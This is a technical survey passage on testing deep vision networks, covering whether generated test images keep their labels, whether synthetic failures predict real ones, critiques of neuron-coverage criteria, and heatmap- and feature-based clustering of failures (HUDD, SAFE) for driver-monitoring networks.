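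Making a photograph of the digit 6 slightly darker preserves the label, but turning it upside down may not, because it then looks like a 9. If a network correctly answers "9", an automatic test records an error. Whether an alteration preserves the label also depends on the task. A car in a mirror image is still a car, while a mirrored house number may not be a number at all. *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020), which uses altered copies of an image to estimate how confident a classifier should be, found mirroring a poor choice for house numbers. In tests of models that answer questions about pictures, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) treats rotation with similar caution because, unlike changes to colour or brightness, it can change the answer to a question about where things are.

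Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often the assumption fails. They ran five generators and asked 220 people what the resulting pictures showed. Two people assessed each picture, and the study discarded those on which they disagreed about whether it was valid, meaning recognisable as belonging to the task. For photographs of house numbers, the results were:

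| Generator | What it changes | Valid pictures | Valid pictures that kept their digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepXplore | Pixels: light, patches | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels: slight noise | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | The input of an image-generating network | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of an image-generating network | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | A line drawing of the digit | 61% | 9% |

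The classifier's answer differed from the original label for all of these pictures, so each would normally count as an error. But for about nine in ten of Sinvad's pictures, the original label no longer applied. They looked like real house numbers but showed a different number. Two automatic validity checkers accepted all of them, because such checkers test whether a picture resembles the training data, not whether its label is correct. The original label still applied more often for handwritten digits (54% to 99%) and ImageNet photographs (83% to 100%), although the ImageNet figures come from at most 20 pictures per generator.

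Because asking people about every picture is slow, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) uses a sample of human answers to set a limit on how strong each kind of alteration can be before people's performance suffers. People see each picture for a fifth of a second, and a statistical test on their answers determines the limit. Viewing five thousand pictures takes only 1,000 seconds, but each limit holds for a single task, type of image and alteration, so testers have to collect new answers for each combination.

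Another approach does not require the correct answer. *DeepRoad* (2018) generates snowy and rainy versions of road scenes and checks that the network's driving behaviour stays consistent with the original scene, a rule known as a metamorphic relation. This rule cannot detect a network that makes the same error in both versions, and it may be too strict, since a careful driver slows down in snow. It makes more sense for steering, which is the only output that *DeepTest* (2017), an earlier tool guided by neuron activity, checked.

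### Whether a synthetic failure predicts a real one

An altered picture can keep its label and still look unrealistic. *DeepTest* acknowledges that its artificial rain and fog may not be exactly reproducible in reality, because real weather depends on factors such as the position of the sun and the size of the drops.

Newer test generators use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, kept the car from a photograph and used a diffusion model to repaint everything around it. At each step, the program used the detector's gradient to steer the new surroundings towards ones that cause errors. Only 6.58% of the resulting pictures caused a failure, in which the detector missed the car, mistook it for something else or reported objects that were not there.

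Zarei and colleagues report, as evidence of realism, that image similarity measures did not differ significantly between the pictures that caused failures and the rest. This is weak evidence, because the measures compare each picture with the original photograph and do not show whether the new scene could exist. The paper applies them to 76 pictures of a car, and 6.58% of 76 is five. If those five were the failures, the test would have missed all but very large differences. Some generated pictures also contained uneven road markings or unnatural objects.

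Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, start from noise alone and adjust a small additional network until the generated picture causes the intended error. People rated the resulting pictures up to 90% more realistic than those from existing methods. Realism makes a failure more relevant, but a person's rating cannot show that the classifier would fail on a photograph of the same scene. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) similarly notes that measures of image quality do not show whether a detector trained on real images responds to a generated frame as it does to the real one.

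*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares the effects of artificial and real-world corruptions on segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. The researchers tested networks trained on Cityscapes on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions and on real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across networks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

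| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow was a good guide to real snow, even though it looked different to people, but artificial frost was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness disturbance makes pictures lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial disturbances are a reliable proxy when comparing networks, meaning that they show which network copes better overall. Two networks could rank the same way on artificial and real images and still fail on different pedestrians in the two sets.

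Results for fully generated images are similar. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used pictures from four recent image generators and found that a network's error on them at least roughly indicated its error on real photographs. But the networks were trained only on synthetic pictures, so the result may not hold for a detector trained on photographs of real streets.

Only a few studies have repeated individual synthetic failures in reality. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) took two scenarios in which a self-driving car behaved unsafely in simulation and ran them eight times on a test track. Five runs were unsafe, including one that ended in a collision. Simulation also underestimated the danger at times. In one scenario that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres, but it fell to 1.94 metres in one run on the track.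 These runs tested the whole vehicle, so they do not measure how often its vision network would repeat an error. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes its formal treatment of the agreement between synthetic and real tests as a first step. For now, a synthetic failure is a good reason to look for similar real images and test the network on them.

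### What the chosen dimensions leave out

Dreossi and colleagues could not have learned how rain, a second car or a parked caravan affects SqueezeDet, however many pictures they generated, because their cube had no dimension for any of these. The engineer's choice of dimensions limits which weaknesses the test can find.

Adding dimensions helps, but the number of pictures needed grows quickly. A grid with ten values per dimension needs 1,000 pictures for three dimensions and ten billion for ten. The obvious dimensions may also be the wrong ones. *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2024) criticises driving tests that vary the size, colour and shape of single objects but ignore their relation to the surroundings. For example, a network might recognise people in front of buildings but miss them in front of a park. A test that varied only the person's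 height and clothing on a city street would not reveal this.

Diffusion models only partly remove the restriction. Zarei and colleagues still had to describe the surroundings they wanted, such as fog, glare or snow. The method of Weissl and colleagues needs no such list or starting photograph, but it can produce only what its diffusion model has learned to generate. Its failures are also harder to interpret. A failing point in the cube of Dreossi and colleagues gives the car's position, its distance and the contrast, while a failing picture from a diffusion model may differ from a harmless one in many ways, and someone still has to find out which differences caused the failure.

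## Choosing tests by the network's internal activity

Testers can look for pictures that activate unused parts of the network, rather than choosing dimensions in advance as Dreossi and colleagues did. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this idea by analogy with code coverage, a standard measure in software testing.

### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Tests cannot reveal a mistake in a line that never runs. Suppose a calendar program handles leap years in a separate block of ten lines and all the test dates fall in 2023. The coverage report lists those ten lines as unexecuted, so the tester adds a date in 2024.

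A neural network's program has no blocks of code that run only for some images, because every image goes through the same multiplications and additions. Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, and the inputs executed 100% of the code every time. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so the code can run without a fault even when the weights make the answer depend on a caption.

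Pei and colleagues therefore count neurons, the units that each produce one activation. In a CNN they seem to treat a whole feature map as one neuron, because their count of 14,888 for VGG-16 matches that network's design on this basis. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

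Here $T$ is the set of test inputs, $N$ is the set of neurons, and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. An invented layer of five neurons might respond to three images like this:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Image B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Image C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

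With a threshold of 0.5, image A activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 2/5, or 40%. Image B activates the same two and adds nothing. Image C activates neuron 2, which brings coverage to 60%. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. The same three images cover 80% of the layer at 0.25 and 20% at 0.75.

The table doesn't record whether the network's outputs were correct. Even if the network missed the pedestrian in image B, a tester who selects images by coverage would discard B.

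In the experiment with ten random inputs, Pei and colleagues scaled the outputs to between 0 and 1 and set the threshold at 0.75. Neuron coverage ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%, so it at least leaves room for improvement, unlike code coverage.

### Making networks disagree

DeepXplore generates its tests. It needs several networks trained for the same task and a starting image that they all classify alike, say as a car. The program picks one of the networks at random, along with a neuron that no test has activated so far. It then changes the image in small steps that increase

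$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the score that network $k$ gives to the original class $c$, $j$ is the chosen network, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the unused neuron. Increasing the first term keeps the other networks' answer at "car". The second term lowers the chosen network's score for "car", and the third activates the unused neuron. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count. The program stops when the chosen network disagrees with the others, and the disagreement serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to label the image.

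Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets: handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, road images with steering angles, PDF files and Android apps. For images, they allowed changes such as making the image lighter or darker, or covering parts of it with black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens. Starting from 2,000 images per network, DeepXplore found 1,720 to 1,930 disagreements for each driving network and at least 1,969 for each ImageNet network. One driving network correctly steered left in the original image but steered right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version.

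These are counts of failing pictures, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that one weakness can produce any number of them. They added neuron coverage to the objective to make the failures more varied, and tested its effect in three runs on handwritten digits.

| Run | Disagreements without the coverage term | Disagreements with it | "Diversity" without | "Diversity" with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
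| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% and raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point. It also increased diversity, measured as the average pixel difference between a generated picture and its starting image. In this experiment DeepXplore could only make the whole picture lighter or darker, so higher diversity mainly means a larger change in brightness and does not show that the failures had more varied causes.

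Because DeepXplore uses disagreement as its oracle, it also cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues consider such shared mistakes unlikely because developers usually build their networks independently, but the three networks for each task generally shared their training data. Three CNNs trained on the same captioned horse images might well all classify a captioned car as a horse.

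### Faults between whole classes

One of Pei and colleagues' smaller experiments suggested another use of activations. In a digit network with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 46. The pattern of active neurons therefore carries information about the class. Neuron coverage discards this information because it only counts the active neurons.

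Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, used these patterns to look for pairs of classes that a network mixes up. Their tool, DeepInspect, needs no correct labels because it groups images by the class the network predicts. For each class $C$ and neuron $N_i$, it estimates how often the neuron fires, meaning that its output exceeds 0.5:

$$P(N_i \mid C) = \frac{\text{images in } C \text{ for which } N_i \text{ fires}}{\text{all images in } C}$$

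Each class then has a list of probabilities, one per neuron, and the distance between classes $a$ and $b$ is

$$\Delta(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(P(N_i \mid a) - P(N_i \mid b)\big)^2}$$

Suppose three neurons fire for violins with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for cellos with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and for trucks with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The distance between violins and cellos is 0.14, while the distance between violins and trucks is 1.28. DeepInspect would report that the network probably confuses violins and cellos.

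For bias, it compares how far two classes lie from a third. With $d_a$ and $d_b$ for the distances of the two classes from the third, the bias is

$$\frac{|d_a - d_b|}{d_a + d_b}$$

If "baby" is 0.4 from "woman" and 0.6 from "man", the bias is 0.2/1.0, or 0.2. DeepInspect averages this value over all third classes to give each pair one bias score. In a real network trained on imSitu, a set of activity pictures, "baby" was much closer to "woman" than to "man", and the network often classified a man with a baby as a woman.

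To check the reports, Tian and colleagues counted the networks' errors on labelled test images. They treated a pair as truly confused if its error rate was more than one standard deviation above the average for all pairs, and defined true bias similarly. The table gives the precision, which is the share of reported pairs that met these definitions. The default setting reports every pair whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average in the suspicious direction. "Top 1%" reports only the most suspicious 1% of pairs.

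| Images | Confusion, default | Confusion, top 1% | Bias, default | Bias, top 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 35% | 100% | 47% | 75% |
| COCO with gender labels | 33% | 100% | 40% | 52% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small pictures) | 26% | 80% | 36% | 58% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| imSitu | 45% | 62% | 57% | 84% |

The paper's headline figures, 72.6% for confusion and 66.8% for bias, are the averages of the two "top 1%" columns. At the default setting, most of the reported confusion pairs are false alarms, although random selection does far worse (6% on COCO). On ImageNet, DeepInspect reported 73,971 pairs, of which 4,014 were real. A simpler method, which compares the last layer's weights for each class, did better than DeepInspect among the top 1% on ImageNet, with a precision of 32%.

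Some of the errors are easy to understand. The COCO network reported a mouse when the picture showed only a keyboard, and it classified women on skis, snowboards and surfboards as men. The ImageNet network mistook cellos for violins. One of the highest bias scores on ImageNet was for Eskimo dogs and rapeseed in relation to Siberian huskies, because the network is more likely to confuse a husky with another dog than with rapeseed. That difference is harmless, so someone still has to decide which unequal distances are a problem.

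The perfect score on COCO also has a simpler explanation in its labels, because each picture can carry several. A picture of a desk with a mouse and a keyboard counts towards both the mouse and keyboard classes, which brings their probabilities closer. Ranking the pairs by distance gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often their labels occur together (a correlation of 0.96), so a developer with access to the training labels could probably have found many of the same pairs by counting.

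DeepInspect is most useful to someone who has the network but no labels for the new images. However, it cannot find weaknesses within a class. Tian and colleagues give the example of black and brown cows that are all labelled "cow", and the same would apply to children who are labelled only as pedestrians.

### The case against neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is a useful guide to testing only if test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults, or at least more kinds of fault. Harel-Canada and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2020. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2020 experiments as showing that raising coverage can make the generated inputs less natural and can even correlate negatively with fault detection. With invented numbers, for example, a tester who went by coverage would choose 1,000 pictures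 that cover 75% of the neurons and reveal 50 errors over another 1,000 that cover 60% and reveal 80.

A plausible reason for this is that a neuron may be unused because no ordinary picture contains its pattern, so a program that tries to activate it may produce a picture no camera would record. Riccio and Tonella found that almost a quarter of DeepXplore's house-number pictures were no longer recognisable as house numbers.

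Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion in its title. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) accepts that high coverage does not show that a test is effective, even though its own testing method is based on neuron activity.

Kim and colleagues partly defend coverage. It measures breadth, so a test set made up entirely of edge cases could reveal many faults at low coverage, just as a single test that exposes a bug in ordinary software covers less code than a hundred routine tests that expose nothing. This is a fair objection to judging coverage by correlation alone, but it has limited force because Kim and colleagues also hold that the purpose of a coverage criterion is to ensure that the tests detect most faults.

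They also point out that most studies of neuron coverage count only adversarial patterns as faults. The results, favourable or not, therefore give little evidence of whether coverage helps to find other faults, such as a reliance on captions or poor performance on children.

### Finer measures

One objection was that a single threshold is too crude. In *k-multisection coverage*, the tester records each neuron's range of outputs on the training data, divides it into $k$ sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. Suppose neuron 1 in the table of five has a training range of 0 to 1, and $k$ is 4. Its outputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 reach only the top and bottom sections, so its coverage is 50%. *Boundary coverage*, which *TensorFuzz* (2018) also describes, counts outputs outside the training range, where the network's behaviour is least familiar. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test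 Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) discusses criteria for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, such as whether a change of sign in one changes the sign of the other.

A finer-grained coverage measure is not necessarily more informative. When Tian and colleagues computed k-multisection coverage separately for the 80 classes of COCO, 52 classes had values between 0.31 and 0.32.

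*Surprise adequacy* instead measures how much a new input's activations differ from those seen in training. One version estimates how likely the activations would be among the training data. Another compares two distances:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert a(x) - a(x_s) \rVert}{\lVert a(x_s) - a(x_o) \rVert}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, $x_s$ is the nearest training image of the class the network predicts, and $x_o$ is the training image of any other class nearest to $x_s$. If the distance from $a(x)$ to $a(x_s)$ is 3 and the distance from $a(x_s)$ to $a(x_o)$ is 4, the surprise is 0.75. An input at distance 6 from the same $x_s$ has a surprise of 1.5, so its activations are further from the predicted class than that class is from the nearest other class. The value has no upper limit. To measure coverage, testers set a lower and an upper bound, divide the range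 between them into buckets, and count how many buckets contain at least one test input.

Diversity metrics measure how much the test inputs differ from one another. They can compare pixels, activations or features extracted by a separate network, and the results can differ. For example, two pictures that look identical to people can produce very different activations. Kim and colleagues applied one such metric, which groups similar images into clusters, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It found 40 clusters, so 40 well-chosen images represented the diversity of the whole set, but they are unlikely to be as thorough a test as all 10,000.

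### The 2026 re-examination

Kim and colleagues mainly challenge Neural Coverage (NLC), a criterion that another group proposed in 2023 to fix the faults of earlier ones. NLC uses no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs in each layer vary, separately and together. That group reported that NLC outperformed the other criteria. Kim and colleagues tested specific assumptions behind those experiments rather than repeating them all. Jinhan Kim, the first author, also helped invent surprise adequacy, so he is not a neutral observer.

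They found that NLC can fall when a tester adds images. If one neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two images, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. NLC's proponents had avoided this by ignoring any image that lowers the value, but that makes the result depend on the order of the images. If the tester starts with 5 and −5, all four images count and the result is 62.5. Starting with 10 and −10 instead leaves the result at 100, because the method ignores the other two images.

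Kim and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by shuffling the same test images 20 times for three networks. The lowest NLC value was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. The last layer also contributed over 89% of the total, so NLC hardly measured the other layers.

They then questioned the original evaluation's assumption that ordinary test images must be a stronger test than slightly perturbed ones that leave the network's answers unchanged. They created 101 faulty versions of a network by imitating developers' mistakes. The ordinary images exposed 44 of these versions and the perturbed images exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that ordinary images are not always the stronger test.

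### Where to look next, and when to stop

Activations have a better record when testers use them to rank individual images, for example to choose which 500 of 10,000 unlabelled photographs to label. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) take each image's activations in the second-to-last layer and estimate how densely the training examples of each class lie around them. An image ranks higher if another class is nearly as dense there as the predicted one, or if few examples of the predicted class are nearby. In 18 comparisons with 23 competing methods on image and text data, this ranking was the best at placing misclassified inputs early in 14 cases and second best in the other four. Li, Chen and colleagues consider coverage and surprise measures ineffective for such ranking because earlier studies found no correlation between them and fault detection.

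Such a ranking can still overlook an unknown insufficiency. If a CNN had learned to recognise horses by a caption, a captioned car might produce activations typical of a horse, and the method would place it near the end of the list. The developer would be more likely to discover the reliance on captions by inspecting heatmaps of correct answers. Activations alone also do not show the cause of an error. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, notes that developers cannot easily tell from a neuron coverage report why a network mishandled an input.

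Coverage is least suitable for deciding when to stop testing. DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage of the ImageNet networks in under 46 seconds, starting from 35 images, and of the driving networks in under 13 seconds, starting from 12. These figures exclude the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. A team that stopped testing at full coverage would have finished in less than a minute without knowing how the network handles children, snow or a new hospital. NLC has no maximum value that could serve as a stopping point. An inactive neuron or an unusual activation pattern can be a good reason to try another image, but estimating how many faults remain requires statistical evidence from images that represent actual use.

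## Sorting the failures of driving perception networks

A large test can produce thousands of errors without showing what caused them. In one test, a network that predicts gaze direction from images of a driver's eye was right on about 96% of 132,630 images, which left 5,371 errors. Researchers sorted the errors in the eight driving videos by inspection, but doing the same here would take far longer, and a cause behind only 50 of the errors could easily be missed.

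The gaze network came from IEE, a Luxembourg company that makes sensors for cars. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues worked with IEE to develop HUDD (heatmap-based unsupervised debugging of DNNs), which they describe in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). HUDD sorts the failing images into groups, so an engineer has to look at only a few from each. It relies on the same assumption as spectral relevance analysis, that images with similar heatmaps have a common explanation, but it uses only the images the network got wrong.

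### How HUDD groups the errors

HUDD works as follows:

1. For each failing image, compute a heatmap of every layer inside the network with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These heatmaps give the relevance of each unit in the layer, not of each pixel.
2. For each layer, measure how much the heatmaps of every two images differ.
3. Start with each image in a group of its own and keep merging the two groups whose union adds the least variation. Stop at the number of groups beyond which further splitting would bring little benefit.
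4. Keep the grouping from the layer with the most compact groups.
5. Have an engineer look at a few images from each group and work out what they have in common.
6. Collect new images without labels, select those whose heatmaps are closest to the failing images in each group, and have people label them.
7. Duplicate images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, add them to the original training images, and train the network further.

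The distance in step 2 is the ordinary Euclidean one. With $H_a$ and $H_b$ for the heatmaps of images $a$ and $b$ in one layer, scaled so that all values lie between 0 and 1, it is

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \big(H_a[i,j] - H_b[i,j]\big)^2}$$

Here $j$ stands for a feature map and $i$ for a position in it. The eighth layer of AlexNet, which most of the tested networks are based on, has 256 feature maps with 169 positions each, so every image has 43,264 values to compare.

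For step 4, HUDD gives each layer a score. If a layer has $K$ groups, $n_k$ is the number of images in group $k$, $n$ is the number of all failing images, and $D_k$ is the average distance between two images in group $k$, the score is

$$W = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, D_k$$

and HUDD picks the layer with the lowest score. Suppose one layer has a group of 60 images with an average distance of 2 and a group of 40 with an average distance of 3. The sum is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, and dividing by the two groups gives 1.2. Another layer with the same sum but four groups scores 0.6 and wins, although its groups are no more compact on average. The formula therefore favours layers that split the errors into many groups.

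Fahmy and colleagues published five of the groups for the gaze network. In two, the pupil was barely visible. In two others, the gaze was close to the border between two directions. The fifth group contained eyes looking straight ahead. The network could choose among eight directions, such as "top left" and "bottom centre", but its developers had not included a class for "middle centre", so any answer for these eyes was wrong. In ISO's terms this is an insufficiency of specification, and retraining with the same eight classes would not remove it.

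### Whether the groups match causes

Nobody knows the true cause of every error, so Fahmy and colleagues used simulated images, for which the simulator records properties such as the gaze angle and the distance between the eyelids. They listed in advance the values at which they expected errors, such as an angle on the border between two gaze directions. They counted a group of failing images as explained if one of these properties varied at least 50% less within the group than among all failing images and its average in the group was close to one of the listed values.

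| Network | Failing images | Groups | Explained groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 13 of 15 |
| Eyes open or closed | 506 | 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Positions of facial features | 1,554 | 71 | not assessed |
| Traffic signs (real photographs) | 2,317 | 20 | not assessed |
| Glasses or no glasses (real photographs) | 838 | 14 | not assessed |

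The paper does not explain why only 15 of the 16 gaze groups were assessed. Grouping the errors still saves effort, because an engineer who looks at five images per group sees only 80 of the 5,371 gaze errors, or 355 of the 1,554 errors with facial features.

The criterion is fairly lenient, however. The borders between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, and an average counted as close to a border if it was within a quarter of that distance, which is true of half of all possible angles. Requiring lower variation as well makes the criterion stricter, but Fahmy and colleagues did not report how many random groups of the same sizes would have passed.

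The groups that failed the criterion are more interesting for finding unknown insufficiencies. The two unexplained groups for head pose showed people with visible white teeth. None of the training images showed teeth, which stand out in grey pictures and may have confused the network. Teeth were not on the list of expected problems, so the automatic check counted these groups against HUDD, although they may be its most useful finding. An engineer could test this explanation by closing the mouths in the simulator and rerunning the network on the same heads.

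### What retraining gained

Step 6 selects new images in the same proportions as the original errors. In the experiments, HUDD chose about 30 new images for every 100 failing images in a group, or 1,615 from a pool of 72,500 for the gaze network. Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD's retrained networks with networks retrained on the same number of newly labelled images drawn at random from the same pool. They tried two versions of the random method, and the table gives the results for the better one.

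| Network | Accuracy before | After random selection | After HUDD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Positions of facial features | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Glasses or no glasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

HUDD's largest gain was 30.24 percentage points, for facial features, but random images produced a gain of 28.84 points. The original training images for this network and the head-pose network showed only six simulated faces, and the new images added two more, so almost any selection of new faces would probably have helped. HUDD's own contribution is the difference between the last two columns, which ranges from 0.30 to 2.08 points.

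Even this difference may slightly overstate HUDD's advantage. HUDD selected new images that resembled errors in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same test set. The random methods did not use those errors to select images. A fresh test set would have shown how much of the advantage carries over to other images.

### SAFE: sorting by appearance

HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, which companies often lack because they buy networks from suppliers. Two years later, largely the same group presented an alternative called SAFE (safety analysis based on feature extraction) in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022). SAFE needs no information about the tested network except which images it got wrong.

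SAFE feeds the failing images to a different network, a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet. It describes each image using 512 values from a late layer rather than the network's classification. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses these to 256 values while keeping as much of the variation between images as possible. SAFE then groups the descriptions with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions.

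DBSCAN has two settings, a distance and a minimum number of neighbours. An image with at least the minimum number of neighbours within that distance is a core point. Core points within that distance of each other join the same group, along with their neighbours, and the algorithm discards every other image as noise. For the head-pose network, SAFE used a distance of 0.9 and a minimum of nine, which sorted the 1,580 errors into 20 groups. In two of the published groups, one of the person's eyes was out of view, and in two others, the head was at an angle near the border between two classes.

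Attaoui and colleagues also point out a weakness in HUDD's distance. It adds up the differences in all of a layer's units, although only a small share of them may matter for an error. Many negligible differences can therefore outweigh a few important ones. If two heatmaps of the AlexNet layer above differ by a meaningless 0.01 in each of the 43,264 values, the distance between them is 2.08. If they instead differ by 0.4 in each of just 20 important units, which could indicate a different cause, the distance is only 1.79.

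SAFE has the opposite problem, because it groups images using features from a different network than the one that failed. It might put two pictures of the same man in one group even if the tested network failed on one because of his teeth and on the other because of poor light. In principle, a heatmap should separate these two cases. The SAFE paper reports better overall results than HUDD's, but the two methods differ in both their clustering and their features, so a broader comparison is needed to tell whether the heatmaps caused HUDD's weaker results.

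### Recovering causes that the researchers had planted

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2024) compares 99 pipelines for grouping failing images. Each pipeline describes the images in one of 11 ways, compresses the descriptions in one of two ways or not at all, and groups them with one of three clustering algorithms. The descriptions include the internal heatmaps from HUDD, heatmaps of the pixels, and features from four networks trained on ImageNet.

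The researchers took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed, so they knew what had caused each failure. They tested six networks: the ones for gaze, eye closure and head pose, and three others that detected unattended children, predicted steering angles and located cars. They added noise or blur, darkened the picture, or shrank it and put a black frame around it. For some networks they also drew a mask, glasses, sunglasses or a hand on the driver's face, or placed an unfamiliar object such as a washing machine on the rear seat. Each combination of a network and an alteration is a failure scenario, and there were 29 in total. The researchers also mixed in some of the networks' ordinary errors.

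They measured purity and coverage. The purity of a group is the share of its images that come from its most common scenario, so a group of 18 blurred images and two dark ones has a purity of 90%. Coverage is the share of scenarios that make up at least 90% of some group, so this group covers blur but not darkness.

The table compares HUDD's heatmaps with plain image features from VGG-16. DBSCAN is the clustering algorithm throughout, because the comparison is clearest when everything else stays the same. UMAP is a compression method that tries to keep each image close to its nearest neighbours, and here it reduces each image to only two values.

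| Compression | Purity, heatmaps | Purity, image features | Coverage, heatmaps | Coverage, image features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.3% | 87.5% | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| PCA | 50.5% | 87.7% | 15.8% | 54.6% |
| UMAP | 63.1% | 94.3% | 76.7% | 96.7% |

Image features did better in every row. Attaoui and colleagues recommend the pipeline with VGG-16 features, UMAP and DBSCAN. Compression also mattered, since UMAP more than doubled the coverage of the heatmaps. The original SAFE most resembles the pipeline with image features and PCA, which covered little more than half of the scenarios. None of the 99 pipelines reproduces the original HUDD, because the researchers left out its hierarchical clustering after it did poorly in a preliminary trial.

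Training the VGG-16 further on images from the tested network's own task made the results much worse. With UMAP and DBSCAN, coverage fell from 96.7% to 16.7%. The extra training images contained none of the alterations, and the VGG-16 probably lost general features that would have distinguished them. Teams looking for unforeseen problems should therefore be careful about adapting their tools to the data they already have.

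### How far the comparison settles the question

The choice of alterations probably put heatmaps at a disadvantage. Noise, blur, darkness and shrinking, which affect the whole picture, account for 24 of the 29 scenarios. A heatmap marks what the network relied on, which can differ from one blurred picture to the next. Attaoui and colleagues note that two blurred faces may have quite different heatmaps if one has a shadow on the mouth and the other has a shadow on the eyes. Only five scenarios involved a weakness that occupies a small part of the picture, such as the visible teeth.

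Heatmaps did better on errors the networks made without any alteration. For the gaze, eye-closure and head-pose networks, the researchers again used simulator values to assign causes. The pipeline combining HUDD's heatmaps, UMAP and DBSCAN had an average purity of 92%, the highest of all 99 pipelines, and a coverage of 91%. The recommended pipeline had a purity of 87% and a coverage of 100%. The researchers prefer it because missing a cause is worse than looking through a slightly mixed group, which seems right for safety work.

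These purity figures are less impressive than they look. Of the 283 errors from the eye-closure network, 279 belonged to the same scenario, an unrealistic picture with the pupil partly beyond the eyelid, so any large random group of them would be about 99% pure. Across the three networks, large random groups would average about 55% purity, and several of the weaker pipelines scored no better. The scenarios also came from a list of expected problems, so this part of the study could not measure whether a pipeline would find an unexpected one, such as the teeth.

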